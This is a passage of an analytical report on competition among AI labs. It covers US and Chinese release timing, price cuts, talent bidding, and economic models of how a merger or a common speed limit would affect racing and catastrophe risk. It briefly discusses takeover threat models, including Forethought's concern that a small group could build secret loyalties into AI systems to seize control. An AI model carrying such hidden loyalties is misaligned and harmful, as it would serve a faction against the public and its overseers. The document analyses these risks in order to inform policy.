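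Within three weeks of K3's release, Google launched new low-cost Gemini models, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI cut Luna's price. *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* (Lv, 2026) reports that OpenAI then gave free users unlimited text chats with Luna. Anthropic did not join the price cutting. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) called it the "clearest holdout" because it kept charging premium prices for its best models.

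The table sets these replies beside some replies to US rivals.

| Rival's act | US lab's next move | Gap | Sign of a changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini | 11 days | Weak: Altman had announced it before R1 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 days | None |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 8 days | None |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cut to GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 days | A very large cut soon after launch |
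| Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, 2022 | ChatGPT | About 2 weeks | Insiders described an order to hurry |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days | Altman's memo and a reported change of date |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Minutes | One launch reportedly moved by 15 minutes |

The time between releases doesn't show whether a lab was responding to a foreign or a domestic competitor. Opus 4.6 came out nine days after Kimi K2.5, and GPT-5.3-Codex came out 20 minutes after Opus 4.6, according to *Kimi K2 vs Claude Opus vs GPT-5 Coding 2026* on the programming blog baeseokjae. But comparable models came out more than once every two weeks, so almost any launch would have been followed by an apparent response within days.

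The evidence that labs changed their plans differs more between American and Chinese rivals. Insiders said OpenAI hurried launches because of Anthropic and Google, but there is no comparable account of a US lab moving a launch because of Moonshot. Reporters may have asked more often about American rivals, but the same insiders would have known about a response to a Chinese one. The best example of a response to Chinese competition is the cut to Luna's price, which probably had more to do with DeepSeek than with Moonshot's K3.

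US labs can also ask the government to act against Chinese rivals, an option that rarely works against other US labs. After K3, Anthropic repeated its calls to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February it had accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting some 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Amodei said Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models.

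US companies did not unite against the Chinese models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defended open-weight models while some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) noted that the letter's 235 signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Companies that sell chips or cloud computing benefit from cheap models, whichever country produces them.

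### Was Claude Opus 5 a reply to Kimi K3?

Opus 5 is the most striking of the possible replies, because it overtook K3 on the Intelligence Index eight days after K3's release. Anthropic cannot have built it in that time, so K3 could at most have affected the launch date. The model's *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 190 pages and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* also quotes many customers who had tried the model before launch.

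There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the release date of Opus 5. The announcement compares the model mainly with Anthropic's own models and does not mention K3, and Anthropic kept the price the same as for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had other reasons to launch that month. Fortune (2026) reported that customers were complaining about how many tokens Fable 5 used, and that OpenAI had stressed efficient token use when it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude model comes close to Fable 5* (2026) presented Opus 5 as a response to Google, which had just released Gemini 3.6.

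Anthropic's usual pace would also have put a launch at about that time. It released Fable 5 on 9 June and Sonnet 5 at the end of the month, as The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* pointed out. Including Opus 5, that is one launch about every 22 days. At that rate, the chance of an Anthropic launch in the eight days after any given date is 8/22, or 36 percent. If three labs launched that often and ignored each other, the chance that at least one would appear to reply within eight days would be

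1 − (1 − 8/22)³ = 74 percent.

### Do labs keep finished models in reserve?

Some commentators think US labs keep trained models ready and release them when a competitor gets ahead. Taboga found the releases after K3 consistent with this idea but wrote that "no public evidence confirms it".

Labs do have models that customers cannot yet use. The newsletter mtslive reported in *Moonshot's Red Queen* that Anthropic finished the main training run for its Mythos model in February 2026 but did not release Fable 5 until June. Testers had GPT-5.6 for two months before OpenAI began a limited release. But these delays had other explanations. Anthropic worried that criminals would use Mythos to break into computer systems, and the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's release.

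The average number of models a lab has in preparation equals its launch rate multiplied by its preparation time. So a lab that launches every three weeks and spends nine weeks testing and preparing each model has three in preparation at any moment. One of them will often be nearly ready when a rival launches, even if the lab never holds back a finished model.

Holding back a finished model for eight weeks would also cost a lab about a third of the model's lifetime revenue in a market that wasn't growing, based on the earlier estimate of how quickly models lose sales. The loss would be smaller if the lab's older models kept selling well. A reserve therefore makes the most sense for minor improvements that the lab was in no hurry to sell.

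Anthropic can't have held Opus 5 in reserve for long. The model's training data run to May 2026, so it launched at most 12 weeks after that data ended, and Anthropic spent part of that time training and testing it. An internal record would be evidence that a lab had held a model back if it showed that the lab had finished its tests, had no safety or computing reason to wait, and launched only after a rival did.

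If labs do keep such models in reserve, a foreign release changes when customers get them but not when the labs build them. The reserve would be just as useful against an American competitor.

### Rivalry inside China

Chinese AI companies compete with each other in many of the same ways as US labs. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model and soon cut its price. Alibaba, Baidu and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also cut theirs. The sample job cost $1.96 with DeepSeek, $1.32 with ByteDance's Doubao and $0.72 with Alibaba's Qwen-Long, and Baidu made two small models free. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models directly in mainland China, so these companies competed mostly with each other for customers there.

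Chinese labs also launch close together. Intelligibberish's *Five Chinese AI Labs Are Launching Major Models Before Lunar New Year* (2026) describes releases by Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax before the holiday on 17 February. The shared holiday explains the dates even if the companies weren't watching each other. The billions of yuan that companies spent on attracting users over the holiday are better evidence of rivalry.

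The lead among Chinese developers changed hands repeatedly in 2026, passing from DeepSeek's V4 in April to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July (Fortune, 2026). Three days after K3, Alibaba announced an early version of a new Qwen model, although it invests in Moonshot. Politics may have influenced K3's release date. O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, thought it was probably no coincidence that Moonshot unveiled K3 shortly before President Xi Jinping opened the country's main AI conference.

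Investors seem to have expected K3 to hurt other Chinese labs most. Zhipu's shares fell 35 percent between 15 and 17 July, and MiniMax's fell 17 percent. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet listed, fell 1.8 and 5.0 percent. Taboga suggests that Zhipu and MiniMax were more exposed because they sold similar models without the customer base and other products that protect the large US labs. The comparison is rough, because the futures trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges and other bad news was moving shares that week.

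Chinese companies have bid up researchers' pay too, according to Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which draws on interviews with headhunters, recruiters and researchers. A few people on each company's model team earn 100 million yuan (about $14 million) or more. Ordinary researchers earn 2 to 3 million yuan, and one tripled their pay by changing companies. One headhunter thought only about 200 people in China could lead a large training run.

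ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, lost nearly 70 senior technical staff in 2025. At the end of that year, the company raised spending on bonuses by 35 percent and on pay rises by 150 percent. ByteDance also keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas, so that work can continue if a competitor hires one whole team. The second team is a cost of rivalry, since a company without rivals would have less reason to pay for it.

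An anonymous employee of a large Chinese technology company said the company had tried to weaken a competitor by hiring away its staff. It listed the rival's ten most important people and tried to recruit each of them. If they refused, it encouraged them to start their own companies and offered to help find investors. In the terms used earlier for bidding between labs, the company valued the rival's loss even when it gained no employee itself. The employee did not say how many people left.

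China's government has tried to restrain destructive price competition, which officials call "involution". Its 2025 campaign concentrated on industries such as electric cars, solar panels and food delivery, and it is unclear whether it affected the price of AI models. Some AI prices did rise in August 2026. DeepSeek, for example, announced an API price increase on the day OpenAI made Luna's text chats unlimited. A shortage of computing capacity is a simpler explanation for such increases than government pressure, because a company that cannot serve its existing customers gains little by cutting prices to attract more.

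Chinese competition also depends on the state in ways that US competition does not. Public investment funds and computing vouchers make it cheaper to start and run an AI company, which probably increases the number of rivals. Xi has publicly committed China to open-source AI, as the newsletter Interconnects noted, and this encourages companies to release models that their competitors can study and use.

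Chinese companies compete with US labs abroad and recruit from them, so China does not show what happens without a foreign competitor. ByteDance, for example, put Wu Yonghui, a former Google DeepMind vice-president, in charge of Seed. China does show that a strong foreign rival doesn't stop companies in one country from competing with each other. Its 2024 price war comes closest to rivalry without a foreign competitor, because US labs had little part in it.

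### What would weaken and what would remain

If Chinese models disappeared, competition would weaken most at the cheap end of the market. One investor told Axios that open-source models would eventually handle 95 percent of businesses' queries. The best of these models are Chinese, and US companies might not produce equivalents. Meta, once the main American supplier of open models, released Muse Spark 1.1 without open weights in July 2026. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have released open models, but without Chinese competition they would have less reason to make those models strong enough to compete with paid products.

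The political case for speed would also weaken. The day after K3's release, the White House adviser David Sacks criticised bans on new data centres and proposals for the government to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) described his comments as a possible reply to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Sacks's argument depends on foreign developers who do not have to follow American rules. Without them, opponents of regulation could still argue that it was costly or badly designed, but not that it would let China take the lead.

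A common rule would be easier to enforce without a foreign competitor. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that cited intense competitive pressure and asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. If every frontier lab were American, a national effort could cover them all.

Labs might also feel freer to hold back dangerous models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group of software providers access to Mythos so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. mtslive argued that competition from open-weight models makes this less useful, because a comparable open model might now appear five months after a leading lab finishes its main training run. If the lab takes two months to get its model to defenders, the defenders have only three months to use it. K3 was probably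 not good enough at hacking to end this head start. Without Chinese developers, the pressure to release would ease unless an American company published the weights of a similar model.

Chinese competition can also slow US labs down. Semafor reported that the US government was asking labs to delay releasing powerful models for a month while it checked them for national security risks. If some of that concern is about China, the checks might be shorter without a foreign competitor. US labs would also keep more of their revenue in that case and could spend it on training.

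The rivalry over flagship models and researchers would continue. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI was planning for price cuts by Anthropic in June 2026, a month before K3. Most well-known moves by researchers are between American employers, although Chinese companies also hire from US labs. OpenAI would still have a reason to launch the day before Google's annual conference.

Without foreign rivals, a US developer could gain even more by beating a domestic one. In the demand model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to OpenRouter data, three US and two Chinese developers with equal capabilities would each hold about 18 percent of the market. A US developer that moved three and a half months ahead would rise to 33 percent, a gain of 15 percentage points. Without the Chinese developers, the same lead would take it from 27 to 46 percent, a gain of 19 points. This assumes that customers would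 spend as much in total without the Chinese models. A lead might also last longer, and so be worth more, if nobody in China were distilling the best US models.

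## How much racing would a merger remove in theory?

In theory, merging the US labs could remove most of the racing between them, because a merged lab would gain little by drawing customers from one of its own products to another. How much this would slow AI development depends on things nobody has measured, such as how dangerous haste is and how much a lab gains by being first. A limit on the pace of development that binds every lab could achieve much of the same slowdown without a merger.

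### When a release pays only because a rival loses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release costs a lab $30 million and earns it $100 million. Of that $100 million, $80 million is business stealing, meaning customers would otherwise have paid it to a rival, and only $20 million is new spending.

An independent lab makes $70 million by releasing. A merged lab owns both products, so the $80 million only moves between them. It would gain $20 million and spend $30 million, a loss of $10 million, so it does not release.

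The rival can make the same calculation. If it has an equally good model ready and the effects simply add up, the first lab's profit changes as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | $0 | −$80 million |
| Lab releases | +$70 million | −$10 million |

Releasing is better for the lab whatever the rival does, yet both lose $10 million when both release, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. A merged lab would avoid it by releasing neither model.

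A merger would stop only the releases that cost the two businesses together more than they bring in. If the new spending were $50 million instead of $20 million, the merged lab would go ahead with the release too.

The same arithmetic applies to racing on launch dates. Suppose launching a month early costs a lab $5 million in lost quality and earns it $12 million, of which $10 million comes from a rival. An independent lab gains $7 million by launching early. If it merged with that rival, the $10 million would only move within the company, so launching early would lose the merged lab $3 million and it would wait.

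### Prices and pay

A merger weakens the incentive to cut prices in the same way. Suppose a lab sells 100 units of usage at $10 each, and each unit costs $4 to supply, so it earns $600. If it cuts the price to $8, it sells 180 units and earns $720. But 60 of the 80 extra units come from a rival that was making $6 on each, so the rival loses $360. If the two labs merged, that loss would outweigh the $120 gain, so the merged lab would keep the price at $10.

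In their OpenRouter study, Zhang and colleagues give a formula for this incentive. If customers do not change how much they use, a firm's most profitable margin, as a fraction of its price, is

1 / (λ × (1 − S)),

where S is the firm's market share and λ measures how strongly customers respond to price. With λ at 1.87, a firm with 27 percent of the market would have a margin of 73 percent. Three such firms start with 81 percent between them. If they merged and nobody else changed prices, the formula and the study's demand model imply that they would charge about 2.7 times as much and keep only about 40 percent of the market. This is a rough estimate, because the authors obtained the value of 1.87 by assuming that labs already set prices this way. It also shows why outside competition matters in the merger case. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, would take many of the customers who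 left.

Researchers' pay would fall too. In the earlier bidding example, two labs pushed a researcher's pay above $70 million, while a merged lab had to beat only a $2 million job elsewhere. The saving would be smaller if the researcher expected to make $20 million from a start-up, because the merged lab would then have to offer at least that much.

Lower pay and higher prices mostly transfer money from researchers and customers to the merged lab. They slow development only indirectly, for example if fewer talented people enter the field. They could also speed it up, because the lab would have more money for computing.

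### Competing firms, a cartel and a social planner

Zhang and colleagues also ran their two-developer release simulation for a cartel, in which firms act as one to maximise their joint profit. In the simulation, the best available technology improves steadily. A release brings a developer's product up to that level, and each month without a release leaves it another month behind.

The paper also calculates what would be chosen by a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts customers' benefits as well as the developers' profits. The table gives the number of releases per developer per year.

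| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Competing firms | Cartel | Social planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% or 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 1% to 3% | No stable pattern | 1.5 to 2 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

When releases are cheap, the cartel makes a third fewer of them than the competing firms do, with one every three months instead of every two. When releases are expensive, the gap almost disappears, with one about every 11 months instead of every 10. A merger would therefore reduce cheap, frequent updates the most.

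In the simulation, the technology improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the cartel delays only products. The simulation can't show whether a merged lab would slow its research.

The planner releases more often than the competing firms at every cost. By ordinary welfare standards, then, the firms innovate too little. A developer that improves its model ignores two effects on other people. It takes profit from rivals, which encourages too much innovation, and it gives customers benefits they don't pay for, which encourages too little. Zhang and colleagues estimated the ratio of the first effect to the second from market shares. Three developers had 27 percent each and the leftover group had 19 percent, which gives

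(1 − 0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.74.

The second effect is larger, so a planner would value a small improvement in capability 17 percent more than the developer does. The ratio is between 0.15 and 0.89 under other estimates of price sensitivity and profit margins.

The conclusion is less informative than it looks, because the study's demand formula and ordinary pricing always give a ratio below one as long as some customers use the leftover group. The calculation also holds rivals' strategies fixed, although the simulation that lets rivals respond gives a result in the same direction.

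At a ratio of 0.74, the hypothetical release that takes $80 million from a rival also gives customers about $108 million in benefits they don't pay for. Society would gain 20 + 108 − 30 = $98 million from the release, but the merged lab would not make it. This is the usual economic case against a merger, and it doesn't account for any danger from the technology.

### Adding a shared risk of catastrophe

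Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes that danger central to a model of three competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of the three labs chooses how much of its computing to devote to making its models more capable. It uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and finishing early improves a lab's chances of winning. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals would win 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were tied.

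Delay gives safety research more time but postpones profits. Gan works out how much an extra month must reduce the accumulated danger before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the labs together accept the month if it cuts the danger by 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of waiting for their money. A racing lab demands much more:

3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percentage points.

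The first term is three times the common-rule figure because a lab that speeds up endangers three businesses but counts only the loss of its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The second term reflects the contest for a prize worth half of the industry's value. Each month's lead improves a lab's odds against each of its two rivals by about 7.5 percent.

The table shows what happens when one or both of these forces disappear. The 37 months in the second row comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates. Gan reports the other figures directly.

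| Case | Computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only: speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule: neither force | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs still finish within six years while spending only 0.06 percent of their computing on new capability, because Gan assumes that their computing doubles every six months. In the extra 51 months it would double more than eight times.

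The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which of two forces Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes over 90 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs first start counting all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

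The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. With either force alone, labs would spend well under half their computing on capability.

Gan also modeled a less dangerous case, in which racing at full speed leads to catastrophe 25 percent of the time. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 44 percent, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. The common rule still cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent, and the takeoff would last about 48 months by Gan's arrival formula.

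A merger would remove both forces, because the merged lab would own all three businesses and would win the prize at any speed. Gan defines the common rule as the single speed that gives the labs the highest joint payoff. A merged lab running the same three efforts would choose that speed too, so Gan's figure of 69 months applies to an ideal merger as well as an ideal rule.

### What the model assumes

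Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based them on judgement. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability, then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose that share. Waiting costs and the hazard externality together explain only 0.75 of the 8.25 percentage points, and the 7.5 points attributed to the contest are what remains.

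The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs raced at the assumed speed, but it cannot show that real labs race or how fast. If the contest were half as strong, the labs would spend 8 percent of their computing on capability and take 29 months, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed, so no contest would be needed to explain it.

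Most of the benefit also depends on a very long delay. If the common rule could add no more than 12 months of delay, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent instead of 6 percent.

Gan leaves out foreign competitors, so the result is closest to a merger with no foreign rival. The paper also gives results for different numbers of labs, which allow a rough comparison of the two hypothetical cases. Suppose the race starts with three US labs and one foreign lab of equal strength.

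| Labs in the race | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three US labs and one foreign lab | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One-nation case: three US labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Merger case: one US lab and one foreign lab | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One US lab and no foreign lab | 69 months | 6% |

On these numbers, merging the US labs slows the race by about 13 months, while losing the foreign lab slows it by less than four, mainly because the merger removes two competitors instead of one. Even so, a single foreign rival keeps the merged lab far from the 69-month pace. The comparison relies on two unlikely assumptions, that the merged lab is no larger than each of the original three and that the foreign lab is just as capable.

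### Can innovation be too slow and too fast?

Zhang and colleagues find too little innovation, while the labs in Gan's model develop AI too quickly. Both can be right, because only Gan counts the risk of catastrophe. The planner in the OpenRouter study counts only profits and customers' benefits. Gan leaves out what customers gain from better models and counts only the labs' own losses in a catastrophe, so a rule designed to protect everyone else might be stricter still.

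A small risk is enough to reverse the ordinary welfare result. The hypothetical release was worth $98 million to society. Suppose rushing it also added a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss would be $100 million, slightly more than the benefit. More releases like this would therefore benefit society only if the added risk from each were below about 1 in 100,000.

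The two papers also cover different decisions, one about how often a lab should release existing technology and the other about how fast it should build something more capable. A lab could release more often while developing new capabilities more slowly. In Gan's model, a common rule shifts computing from capability research to serving customers.

### Fewer firms in other models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms make a race more dangerous, but for a different reason. In its model, the industry divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and more of the pool goes to speed as the number of firms grows.

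When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explained in an interview with her university that a firm that drops out would still suffer in any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Another argument for consolidation follows from this model. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also reduce the danger, because the firms spend some of the money on safety. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, but the paper concludes only that consolidation improves welfare in some environments.

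*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, suggests that a merger would matter most at intermediate levels of danger, where separate firms may either race or hold back. In one example, these levels run from 0.5 to 1.0 on the model's scale. Both firms would earn more if both held back, but a leader that slows down alone earns about 1.5 percent less than one that keeps racing.

A merged lab that kept its two models equally capable would slow down at 0.5 or above, because it would not have to guess what a rival will do. Below 0.5 it would still race, because it would value growth more than safety. Above 1.0, separate firms would already have enough reason to slow down. Between 0.5 and 1.0, two firms can reach the safe pace without merging if each threatens to race permanently once the other breaks the agreement, but the threat works only if they detect a breach soon enough.

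If a foreign rival remains, a merger may leave the most dangerous race in place. A merged American lab and a Chinese one could be in the position Tan describes, where even the prospect of a very large shared disaster deters neither from racing.

### One Western project

The economic models treat a merged lab as one decision-maker that faithfully maximises its profit. Forethought's note on a single Western AGI project considers how such an organisation might behave in practice. It concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

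The rivalry between teams that Forethought warns of could recreate the contest in Gan's model inside the merged company if managers gave the next large training run as a prize to whichever team finished first. A merger would let managers avoid this by rewarding teams differently, but it would not guarantee that they did.

Researchers might also leave to found competitors, as the founders of Anthropic and Discovery Loop did. They would have more reason to leave if the merged lab paid less and released less. The hypothetical release that the merged lab refused would still earn a newcomer $70 million, because the $80 million would come from another company's business.

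The cost of training is the main barrier to such newcomers. Forethought points out that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could each cover their costs with half the revenue. A government could keep new labs out by controlling who may train large models, but a government able to do that could probably also enforce a common rule on separate labs.

A single project might increase the American lead over China by combining the labs' computing. In Gan's model, a lab with three times the computing and the same 50 percent research share would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18. A larger lead would give the project more time to pause later, when the technology was most dangerous.

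Forethought lists several reasons why a merger might not reduce racing with China. The merged project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might combine its own labs, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. Pausing could also become harder politically, because the government would have to explain why it was slowing a project it had created to beat China. Forethought is unsure whether the US lead would grow, but its best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify.

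A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best security staff, but it would also be a more valuable target. If it grew larger than the separate labs combined, it might have more employees and buildings for spies to exploit. The government could instead provide strong security to several labs, or require it of them.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing labs have the expertise and motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell good models to survive, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Forethought worries that a small group could build secret loyalties into the AI systems and use them to seize control of the country.

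The law could limit a single project's power, but its leaders might find legal limits easier to abandon than the need to compete. Forethought suggests restricting the project to early training and safety testing, with private companies adapting and selling its models. The companies would then compete for customers, but would not run separate efforts to build the most capable model.

People will weigh these arguments very differently depending on how dangerous they think AI is. Forethought's writers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and say that a higher figure could change their conclusion. Gan assumes 75 percent in the main case, but only for a takeoff at full speed. Someone who accepts Gan's figure might tolerate a lot of concentrated power to avoid the race.

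### What needs a merger?

The table compares what an ideal merger and an ideal common rule on research speed would achieve.

| Effect | Merger | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slower capability research | Yes, if the leaders choose it | Yes, if every lab obeys |
| Fewer rushed launches | Yes | Partly, as labs would still compete over dates |
| Combined computing and know-how | Yes | No |
| A single organisation to guard | Yes | No |
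| Competition on prices and pay | Lost | Kept |
| Rivals able to expose misconduct | Lost | Kept |

The largest benefit in Gan's model is slower research, which does not require a merger. Combining computing power and having only one organisation to guard do require a merger, but combined computing power also makes it possible to go faster, and a single organisation attracts more serious attacks.

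Unlike a common rule, a merger doesn't require anyone to check whether each lab is secretly speeding up to improve its chances. Voluntary restraint by one lab achieves much less than either. If one of Gan's three labs slowed to the common-rule speed, the others would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, in which rivals respond to one lab's credible promise of caution by slowing down, and the whole race becomes safer.

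In Gan's model, requiring labs to devote more computing to safety would only partly substitute for limiting their speed. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing to safety instead of 5, they would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. If the labs also faced a common speed limit, it would be 4 percent.

Publishing research could also remove the reason to race. If every lab shared its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan shows that they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they released.

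Forethought suggests a version of the common rule in which a central body must approve the training of any significantly more capable model. The labs would remain separate, so they could still compete for customers and staff and watch each other for misconduct. The approving body would need to know what each lab was training, including models the lab never planned to sell. If the body could not find this out, the case for a merger would be stronger, though outsiders would find it just as hard to see what the merged lab was doing.

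## What happened when rivals merged or agreed to hold back?

No two leading US labs have merged, and no agreement yet binds them to a common pace. The closest cases give little reason to think that a merger or an agreement slows development by itself. Google combined its two AI labs in 2023 to move faster. The labs' own commitments from autumn 2026 either don't limit speed or limit only one company for a short time.

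### Google Brain and DeepMind

Until April 2023 Google owned two AI labs that competed with each other. It had started Google Brain in California in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. Both trained large language models, including LaMDA and PaLM at Brain and Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind, so Google was paying for much of the same work twice. DeepMind had also spent years seeking more independence from Google, without success.

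Competition from ChatGPT led Google to combine its Brain team with DeepMind. The Information's *Alphabet's Google and DeepMind Pause Grudges, Join Forces to Chase OpenAI* reported in March 2023 that the two had begun a joint project called Gemini. On 20 April, Pichai announced a full merger, writing that one team with Google's computing behind it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". He also promised safer and more responsible development, but did not suggest that it would be slower.

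Google released the first Gemini models on 6 December, less than eight months after the merger. The merger was only partly responsible, because the joint project began before it and Google was putting a lot of money and staff into the work anyway. The combined lab kept competing hard with OpenAI, and in 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model's safety documentation.

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind is the only merger of two large AI labs so far. It differs from a merger between rival companies because Google already owned both labs, so it already bore the loss when one took the other's work or staff. The merger ended duplicated effort and disputes over computing, but OpenAI, the rival that worried Google, stayed outside. A merged American lab that worried about China as Google worried about OpenAI in 2023 might behave much as Google did.

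### The merger that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Reuters reported in *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) that the directors asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to replace Altman and merge the two companies, and that he declined.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then on the board, gave a slightly different account in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said he did not know which side approached the other first. He testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, that he opposed the proposal while other directors were more open to it, and that it failed because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

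The deal would have removed the rivalry behind many of the same-day launches and price cuts of 2026. Google, Meta and xAI would have remained as competitors, so only some of the rivals would have merged. The merger might also have failed, because more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. If they had left, the merged company would have faced a new competitor within the same week.

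In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had already promised something close to a merger. It pledged to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was near AGI and to assist it. According to the charter, the pledge might typically apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted by Felstead, was concern about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

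The promise lets OpenAI decide whether a competitor shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI. If Anthropic put its own chance of reaching AGI within two years at 60 percent, OpenAI could put it at 40 percent and keep competing. The clause also applies only near the end of the race, after the labs have done most of their competing, and it leaves the form of help to later agreements. Nothing in OpenAI's 2026 price cuts and launches suggests that it was preparing to assist Anthropic.

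### Chips and hard disks

Economists have used industries with longer records of rivalry and consolidation to estimate how losing competitors affects innovation. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied Intel and AMD, which made nearly all processors for personal computers. In their model, the two companies repeatedly choose prices and research spending, while computer owners decide whether to upgrade or wait for something better. Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004, then simulated the market without AMD.

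Without a competitor, Intel would have improved its processors 4.2 percent faster. This is a small change, since a quality increase of 20 percent a year would have become about 20.8 percent. Prices would have risen much more, and buyers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year.

In this model, Intel keeps innovating as a monopolist because processors last for years. Once most people own one, Intel can sell them another only by making it clearly better, so it competes with its own past products. A monopolist also keeps more of the value of each improvement. Competition with past products is weaker in AI because customers pay for each use of an AI model or by the month, so a merged lab would go on earning from them without releasing anything new.

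*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) studies the hard disk drive industry, which shrank from about a dozen manufacturers in 1996 to three by 2016. In the study's model, firms take turns in random order to decide whether to invest in better technology, buy a rival or leave the industry. Igami and Uetake estimated the costs of those choices from what the companies did, then simulated stricter and looser merger rules.

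They found that the incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three, then changes little as more are added. In their analysis, blocking mergers once three firms remain was roughly the right policy. A stricter rule would have protected competition but reduced the value firms expect from being able to sell the business, which is part of why they invest.

If AI labs resembled disk makers, going from five US labs to three would hardly slow them, while going from three to one would. In the Intel study, however, a lone firm innovates slightly faster than it would with competition, so a monopoly can't be relied on to slow development. Firms in neither industry thought their products might cause a catastrophe, so the studies can't show whether a merged lab would use its freedom from rivals to be careful.

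### Agreements not to recruit

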